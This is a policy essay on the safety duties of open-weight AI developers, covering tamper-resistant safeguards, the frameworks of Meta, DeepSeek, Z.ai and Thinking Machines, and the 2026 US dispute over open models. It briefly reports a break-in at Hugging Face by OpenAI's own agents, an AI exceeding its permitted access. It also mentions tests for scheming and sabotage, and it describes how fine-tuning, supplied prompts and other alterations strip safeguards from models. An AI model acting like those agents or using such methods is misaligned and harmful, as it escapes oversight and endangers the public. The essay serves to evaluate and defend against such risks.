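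If the approach holds up, a developer could publish a model without its most dangerous biological knowledge and offer the full version through its own service to vetted vaccine researchers, whom it could monitor and, if necessary, ban. The researchers would lose some of the benefits of open weights, such as keeping confidential work on their own computers. The developer would also have to guard the full version permanently, because a leak would release the knowledge it had withheld.

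### Why biology is easier to remove than hacking skill

Filtering works best on specific facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is why filtering worked for hazardous biology when other teams had disappointing results with toxic language. A model needs precise knowledge to explain how to modify a virus, but not to be abusive or agree to a harmful request.

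Much of the skill in cyberattacks can't be separated this way. To repair a flaw in a program, a defender has to find it and often show how someone could exploit it, just as an attacker would. A model learns to do this from source code, technical manuals and bug reports, which also teach it to program. A filter that removed enough of this material to prevent hacking would probably ruin the model for software development, one of its main uses. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between offensive hacking and defensive security as an open question for filtering.

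Relearning is probably also easier in cybersecurity than in biology. An attacker can have a model practise on deliberately vulnerable programs and check automatically whether it has broken in, whereas checking a biological procedure may take an expert and a laboratory. Z.ai used post-training alone to more than double GLM-5.3's score for building exploits, which suggests that a good general model can gain much of this skill from practice.

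TAR and REX both lowered scores on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, but a model could fail those questions and still find a flaw in software by reading its code carefully. To show that a safeguard limits hacking, a developer would have to attack the safeguard and then have the model try to break into realistic systems.

The most durable methods are therefore least effective against the skill that now causes the most concern in open-weight models. They could still remove narrower knowledge, such as how particular industrial control systems work, if that knowledge comes from a limited set of documents.

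### Which duties a durable safeguard would help a developer meet

If a safeguard did withstand tampering within a realistic budget, it would help most with Seoul III, where a company explains how it will keep risk below its thresholds, and with the part of Seoul IV that applies before release. The developer could argue that even a modified copy would stay below the threshold, so the residual risk is acceptable. An open-weight developer currently has to base that argument mostly on a model's limited abilities, which gets harder as models improve.

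| Duty | What the safeguard would contribute | What the developer still couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep risk below a threshold at release | Evidence that the danger stays low after modification within the budget | Rule out attackers with a larger budget |
| Block dangerous answers | Similar protection in the subjects it covers | Block other dangerous answers on private copies |
| Monitor use | Nothing | See what people do with private copies |
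| Limit who uses the model | Control over any part that the developer withholds and hosts | Choose who uses the published part |
| Repair a weakness | Nothing | Install a better safeguard on existing copies |
| Roll back or recall the model | Nothing | Replace or remove existing copies |
| Stop deployment if new risks appear | Nothing | End the use of published weights |
| Mark AI-generated images and audio | Nothing, unless it also protects a watermark | Make every copy apply the mark |

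A durable built-in safeguard would have one advantage over monitoring. A host can close an attacker's account only after detecting the attacker, while a model that lacks the relevant knowledge is less useful to the attacker from the start. This would remain true if someone stole the weights, so developers of closed models also have a reason to adopt these methods.

But a developer has to decide before release what to remove, or before training if it uses filtering. If the model later turns out to be dangerous in some other way, the safeguard won't help. For example, removing hazardous biology would have done nothing about GPT-4o's flattery.

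A host whose filter stops working can install another one, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But if, a year after an open-weight model's release, someone publishes an inexpensive way to restore its hazardous knowledge, everyone who kept the weights can use it. The developer's claim about residual risk might have been reasonable when it was made, but it would then be false, and the developer could not make it true again.

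A durable safeguard could therefore make an open release compliant with a pledge to keep a known risk below a threshold, but not with a pledge to monitor, restrict or withdraw the model.

### What evidence a developer would need

A developer that relies on a tamper-resistant safeguard should first state how much data, computing power, expertise and time it assumes an attacker has, and explain why a better-equipped group is unlikely to try to break the safeguard. The possibility that someone will break it later is another reason for the conservative thresholds that Tse and colleagues recommend for open models.

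The developer would then need a meaningful measure of harm. Most of the studies above used the same set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest answer got 46% of the biology questions right, so they removed questions that models could guess and tested some of the others without showing the options. Even a well-designed quiz measures knowledge that might help with a weapon, whereas a threshold usually concerns real help to an attacker, so the developer should add practical tasks, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure.

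The attacks have to be varied and persistent. The developer should fine-tune the model on both hazardous and harmless data, try many settings, repeat each attack with different random choices and report the worst result. It should also supply the missing information in prompts, with and without fine-tuning, because combining the two beat every defence in *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues list other ways to alter a model, including merging it with another model, compressing it, and training it to imitate a more knowledgeable one. They report that nobody has yet systematically used these methods to attack tamper-resistant models.

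Outside researchers should run some of these attacks with full knowledge of how the safeguard works. Qi and colleagues broke TAR by studying why it resisted some attacks, and an attacker could do the same. Developers shouldn't count on keeping the method secret, because people can study the published weights for years.

The developer also has to show that the model is still useful, by testing it on written answers and practical tasks as well as multiple-choice questions. TAR's results on school maths show that a narrow set of tests can easily miss serious damage. A safeguard that makes a model much worse may also fail to reduce risk in practice, because users will choose a less protected model instead.

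Finally, the developer should show that people can't already download an equally capable model without the safeguard. A durable safeguard is most valuable in a model that is well ahead of other open models in a dangerous subject, which is also where a mistaken claim of durability would do the most harm.

No developer has published a complete case of this kind for a leading open-weight model. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, came closer than most when it released its Inkling models in 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the company's own safety tests, early testing by four outside organisations, and a study that used fine-tuning to find the worst the models could do. The company concluded that the release probably wouldn't add material risk beyond that of existing open models, but it didn't base that conclusion on tamper resistance. It calls reducing specialised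 dangerous knowledge through data curation or later training "an active research question rather than an established solution".

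## How open-weight developers have rewritten the duties

A developer that can't monitor, restrict or recall a published model can still write a safety framework around the powers it does have. Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Thinking Machines published such frameworks in 2026. Meta had signed the White House and Seoul commitments, and Z.ai had signed the Seoul ones, so both had earlier promises to adapt. DeepSeek and Thinking Machines had signed neither.

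The documents also differ in how binding they are. Meta and DeepSeek set rules for their own releases. Z.ai and Concordia AI wrote advice for open-weight developers in general, so Z.ai could ignore a recommendation without breaking a promise. Thinking Machines published an essay on how it thinks companies should release weights, with an account of how it assessed its own Inkling models.

The table shows what each document offers for downloaded copies in place of four duties that require control of a model after release. The DeepSeek column relies on press accounts of the company's policy.

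| Duty | Meta | DeepSeek | Z.ai and Concordia AI | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Collect reports of incidents from outside | None described | Watch indirect signals, and have platforms and deployers monitor use | Monitor hosted access before publishing the weights |
| Limit users and filter requests | Test against attackers who can retrain the model | Test without service-side safeguards | Set lower capability thresholds | Vet defenders during a staged release |
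| Roll back or recall | Update the public risk report | None described | "Ecosystem-level responses" | Help others strengthen their defences |
| Halt deployment | Withhold the model until safeguards are good enough | Withhold the weights unless there is a safety margin | Suspend or stage the release | Choose the most open option that the evidence supports |

### Tougher tests in place of filters and account checks

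Without filters and account checks to fall back on, an open-weight developer needs harsher tests than a host does.

DeepSeek assesses downloadable weights separately from its website and API, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The company could therefore approve a model for its own services but refuse to release the weights.

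Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, bases its assumptions about attackers on how a model is released. For a hosted model, Meta assumes that attackers can only send prompts. If it plans to publish the weights, it assumes that they can also retrain the model. Meta's own staff then train the model in dangerous subjects to estimate how capable it could become. OpenAI did much the same with gpt-oss. If Meta hosts a model first and publishes the weights later, it has to update its public risk report.

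In Meta's cybersecurity tests, the same model could pass as a hosted service but fail as an open release, because Meta also tests open releases after fine-tuning. Meta starts with simple hacking challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine, and measures how likely the model is to solve each within ten attempts. If the success rate is below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta rates the risk "moderate or lower" and stops testing. Otherwise it moves on to realistic networks and large software projects.

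Ten attempts may be too few for a downloaded model, because nobody can limit how often people try. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 26% in ten attempts (1 − 0.97¹⁰), well below Meta's limit, but 95% in a hundred. Solving a simple challenge doesn't mean a model could break into a well-defended company, but Meta also allows ten attempts in an example for the harder tests.

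Tse and colleagues base their lower danger threshold for open models on four factors:

- *Deployment environment:* where people run the model, for what purpose and under whose oversight.
- *Threat source:* the people or faults that could cause harm.
- *Enabling capability:* what a well-resourced attacker could get the model to do after fine-tuning it.
- *Societal resilience:* how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for example because its DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences.

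Publishing a model's weights increases the danger from the deployment environment and the threat source, even if the model's abilities stay the same. The risk becomes unacceptable when these three factors together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues recommend judging the factors together instead of testing each one separately, and give no figure for how much lower the threshold should be.

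The resilience factor is the hardest to apply. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but published weights reach every country at once. A developer that considers only countries with good cyber defences and DNA screening would underestimate the danger elsewhere. Tse and colleagues also argue that open weights can improve resilience by giving defenders better tools. A developer could use this argument to count its own release as a reason for allowing it. They partly guard against this by noting that net risk falls only if defences improve faster than attackers gain access to new capabilities.

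### Stricter approval in place of a halt

An open-weight developer has to do all its stopping before publication, so its rules for approving a release matter more than a host's. Meta has changed its rules considerably. When Meta published its first version, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025, it expected to revise it. The change log in the 2026 version shows how it did so:

| Risk before safeguards | Measure in 2025 | Measure in 2026 |
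|---|---|---|
| Critical | "Stop" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| High | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Moderate or lower | "Release" | "Deploy" |

Meta also made the high and critical ratings easier to reach, even though the new labels look like a retreat. In 2025, the main standard was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, which Meta now defines as being an essential controlling factor in it. Meta replaced this in 2026 with "substantially contribute", which requires only that the model be a material factor. More models should therefore need safeguards, and Meta can go ahead with such a model only if it has tested the safeguards and they reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Whether the new framework is stricter overall depends on how good the safeguards have to be.

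In Meta's example for biology, a model rated above "moderate or lower" has to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, which tests how models respond to requests that could help someone develop a biological weapon. Under a typical set of attacks, the minimum is 40%. Meta may raise these figures when the type of release increases the risk.

Meta doesn't specify whether retraining counts as one of the attacks in its example. If it does, ordinary refusal training would almost certainly fail, since some of the stripped models Dombrowski and colleagues tested refused only about 5% of dangerous requests. If it doesn't, a model could pass even though anyone willing to fine-tune it could remove its refusals. Elsewhere in the framework, Meta assumes attackers can retrain an open-weight model, so leaving retraining out here would be inconsistent.

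DeepSeek's policy, published on 3 December, sorts unreleased models into three tiers. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the conditions for each. "Red lines" are levels of risk that the company treats as unacceptable.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
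| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further analysis of the red lines, safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the frontier | A sufficient safety margin below the red lines, written records and committee approval |

DeepSeek assigns separate tiers for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. This is better than one overall score, since a model could be mediocre in general but unusually good at hacking. A new AI Technology Ethics Committee with at least seven members approves the weights of L2 and L3 models.

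The August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro would probably have been L1 in every area, because Concordia AI found it less capable of dangerous tasks than the best open models. DeepSeek could then have published its weights without the committee's approval, although the model's safety scores under attack depended heavily on guardrails that a download wouldn't include.

Tse and colleagues set a more demanding condition for unrestricted release. They place a model in the "green zone" only if the risk is broadly acceptable both for the original and for versions that people might make by removing its refusals or fine-tuning it maliciously. In the "yellow zone", the risk is tolerable only with safeguards from both the developer and the platforms that host the model. The developer of a yellow-zone model would restrict or stage its release, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

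Thinking Machines treats the decision to withhold weights as provisional. It would widen access only when the evidence supports the next step, and it notes that a model held back today may become less risky as society's defences improve. This gives a cautious developer an option between publishing the weights and giving up on openness. But Thinking Machines also wants to move through the stages quickly enough for defenders to learn from current models, which would leave it less time to find faults before the weights are released.

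Thinking Machines thought it wasn't enough to show that Inkling didn't advance the most dangerous capabilities. It also asked whether the model's handling of images and audio, its accessibility or the ease of customising it would make harmful abilities easier to use. This is a useful addition to marginal-risk analysis because two models with the same test scores can require different amounts of work from an attacker.

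Four outside organisations tested the model. FAR.AI looked at chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and Apollo Research looked for signs that the model would scheme, recognise tests or sabotage its work. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users.

### How Meta applied its rules to Muse Spark Open

In October 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open. It had offered the previous version only as a hosted model. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, that version reached "high risk" before safeguards, and Meta used several layers of protection to bring it down to "moderate or lower". If any of those layers ran on Meta's servers, version 1.2 would have had to reach the same rating without them.

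Meta announced that Muse Spark Open "met the thresholds our framework requires for release" and had strong safeguards in every risk category the company measured. The announcement gives neither the model's rating before safeguards nor any result from retraining it. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results, and Meta promises a full evaluation report later. Meta should have published that report before the weights, so that outsiders could question the decision to release the model while Meta could still change it.

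The announcement calls Meta's rules the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", a name that doesn't appear in the April document. Meta may have changed the rules as well as the name, so the thresholds it used may differ from those it set out in April.

Meta also made the model easier to retrain. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), the release included software support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Honest developers need these tools, but other people can use them to undo the extra safety training Meta was relying on.

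Another substitute for a halt, and one that is much easier to check, is to keep a model closed, as Meta does with its more advanced Muse Wonder. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance. Meta hasn't always been clear about its intentions, though. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it wouldn't say whether it would publish the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

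### Monitoring and rollback as other people's work

Approval rules can replace a halt before publication, but they don't help if a model turns out to be dangerous after publication. The four documents provide much less for that case.

Meta promises to monitor malicious cyber use "across our products", which leaves out privately run copies of its models. It also promises to update its risk report if a model is involved in a major incident, and its incident response programme takes information from inside and outside the company. Meta's framework has no clause on rollback or recall.

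TechNode and Yicai Global describe how DeepSeek approves a release, but not what the company would do if it later found that a published model had crossed a red line.

Tse and colleagues deal with this problem most directly. When a published model falls in their "red zone", where the risk is unacceptable, they leave the response to the wider ecosystem. They rely on distribution platforms and the companies that deploy models to check users' identities and monitor use. They also want companies that adapt or host models to have internal safety processes. A developer that publishes its filters with the weights would at least save smaller companies from building their own.

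This division of labour makes sense, but a recommendation from Z.ai and Concordia AI doesn't oblige Hugging Face or a small hosting company to act. Tse and colleagues don't specify who should respond first, how quickly, or who would pay. They also treat it as an open question who is responsible when someone modifies a published model to cause harm. Contracts with large hosts, such as Meta's for Muse Spark Open, could create some of the missing duties.

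Thinking Machines puts more weight on preparing potential victims. Organisations can repair their systems early and learn to catch attacks in progress, and researchers can build defensive tools that use AI. These measures would help against attacks using any model, including stolen models and those from careless developers, but they take time. A software company may repair a flaw in a day, but hospitals and power stations that use the software may take months to install the repair. Thinking Machines also acknowledges that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that expanding access gives more people the chance to misuse them.

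### Tiers that rise with the frontier

DeepSeek's tiers compare a model with its competitors, so the same model can move to a lower tier without becoming any safer. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test of dangerous cyber skills, while the best closed model and an unreleased DeepSeek model both score 70. DeepSeek's model is in L3. Six months later, the best open model scores 75 and the best closed one scores 90. DeepSeek's model still scores 70, but it is now in L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval.

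This follows the logic of marginal risk, but it means the least careful competitor can loosen the rules for everyone else. If one company publishes a dangerous model, DeepSeek could publish any weaker model as L1, provided it passed the ordinary safety assessment.

The red lines limit the problem if they stay fixed, because an L3 model has to stay below them no matter what competitors have released. L2 models are also analyzed against them. TechNode and Yicai Global don't report whether the L1 assessment includes the red lines. If it doesn't, a model could cross one and still be in the lowest tier.

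The shrinking gap between open and closed models also affects L2. If the best open model is as close to the frontier in dangerous skills as it is in general ability, few models will fall between it and the frontier. A developer near the top would then often face either the lightest rules or the strictest, and a small difference in a test score could decide which.

The other documents use comparisons too. Thinking Machines judged Inkling mainly against existing open models. Meta counts a model as "frontier" if training it took at least 10²⁶ calculations or if it is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's own models or the most advanced ones. Meta's framework also covers a model likely to match one that Meta previously found could contribute to a catastrophe. This last condition is valuable because it still applies when competitors improve.

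### Margins that companies judge for themselves

A safety margin is the distance between a model's estimated risk and the level the company won't accept. DeepSeek's "sufficient" margin means little to outsiders without a number or an example.

DeepSeek's ethics committee judges the margin. Its members come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee may invite outside experts when necessary, but it can approve a release without hearing from anyone independent. The written records for L3 models could help DeepSeek learn from a mistake, but they are internal, so outsiders can't use them to challenge a decision.

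At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approves each deployment. Meta promises to publish a report with the evidence for each frontier release, but it may remove trade secrets. Thinking Machines gave outsiders early access to Inkling. That is a better check than a purely internal review, but the company still made the decision.

Closed developers also judge their own safety margins, but they can still restrict a model if they find they were too optimistic. An open-weight developer cannot do this once it has released the weights, so it has a stronger reason to let outsiders examine its decision to release them.

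### The dispute over equal duties

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 turned these questions into a political fight in the United States. The Trump administration considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese companies accused of "distillation" (training a model on another model's answers). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the government not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign.

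Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the company's position a few days later. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed a ban on them. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese open models would protect companies like his from competition without stopping criminals. Instead, he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, covering cyberattacks, biology and alignment. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

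Amodei thinks tests should show whether an open model poses more risk and whether its developer can reduce it. He doesn't propose a fixed limit on capability. He mentions training methods that confine dangerous knowledge to a removable part of the model. He also supports tighter controls on chip exports and measures against distillation, but these concern competition with China more than the duties of open-weight developers.

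One argument that supporters of open weights make against special restrictions is that outsiders can examine the models. Tse and colleagues note that researchers with the weights can check a developer's claims, look for biases and flaws, and simulate attacks more realistically than they could through an interface. Much of what is known about the weakness of refusal training comes from such experiments on Llama and Qwen models. The benefit depends on whether people have the skills to find problems and whether someone acts on what they find.

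Open models can also help defenders, as GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face after the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic says the letter's signatories argued that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, but Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He is most worried about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine could take years. Cybersecurity is less one-sided, because a defender who finds a software flaw first can repair it. The balance probably differs by subject, which is a reason to set separate thresholds, as DeepSeek does.

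A third argument is about power. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called open-source AI a "positive and important force" against centralisation, which he believes could harm safety and the economy, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the text of the industry letter, compares open weights with the open-source software on which most of the internet and many government systems depend. The comparison is fair for economic benefits but weaker for safety, because users of open-source software usually want security fixes, whereas someone misusing an open model wants to keep the old version.

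Some critics suspect the motives of the closed companies. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a warning from David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, that greater scrutiny of open models could become "regulatory capture", in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. The worry is reasonable even if the rules are the same for everyone. A host can pass a test with its filters on, while an open-weight developer has to pass without them, so equal standards will stop more open releases than closed ones. But a model without filters is more dangerous, and a test that didn't account for this would favour open developers instead.

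Defenders of open weights also point out that closed developers don't always keep their models under control. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that the most instructive incident of the period, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, involved no open weights. Closed companies also weaken their promises, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. Wang and colleagues' study gave no evidence that companies with open-weight flagships kept the White House commitments less well than others.

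These examples justify checking closed developers more carefully, but they don't make an open-weight developer any more able to recall a model. A government can also pressure a reluctant host to withdraw a model, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June.

The Next Web uses that episode to criticize Anthropic. The company had objected to the June order partly because other models could do the same things, and the article argues that the July industry letter made the same case for open models. The comparison has some merit, since both arguments depend on how much risk a model adds beyond what is already available. But mandatory testing before release, which Amodei supports, is different from withdrawing a model because of one narrow jailbreak. Anthropic would be inconsistent if it supported blocking an open model that was no more dangerous than one people could already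 download.

Much of the disagreement depends on what "the same duties" means. A rule that every developer must monitor users and be able to withdraw its models amounts to a ban on open release, because no one can comply for published weights. If the rule instead sets the same limit on risk for everyone, an open-weight developer can comply by releasing weaker models or building safeguards that survive retraining. Meta takes the second approach, applying its standards to frontier models "whether they're open, controlled API access, or closed models". European law combines the two. Its exemption for open-source models does not cover frontier models, as Constantin notes, and some of the duties that apply to those models, such as recall, are very hard to carry out for published weights.

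Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Thinking Machines all accept that a dangerous model should pass tests before anyone publishes its weights, so the two sides are closer on this question than the July argument suggests. The four developers differ from Amodei mainly over whether the tests should be compulsory. He also says that testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement. He thinks cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. DeepSeek's new policy already covers biological risks, but DeepSeek wrote it for itself and can change it.
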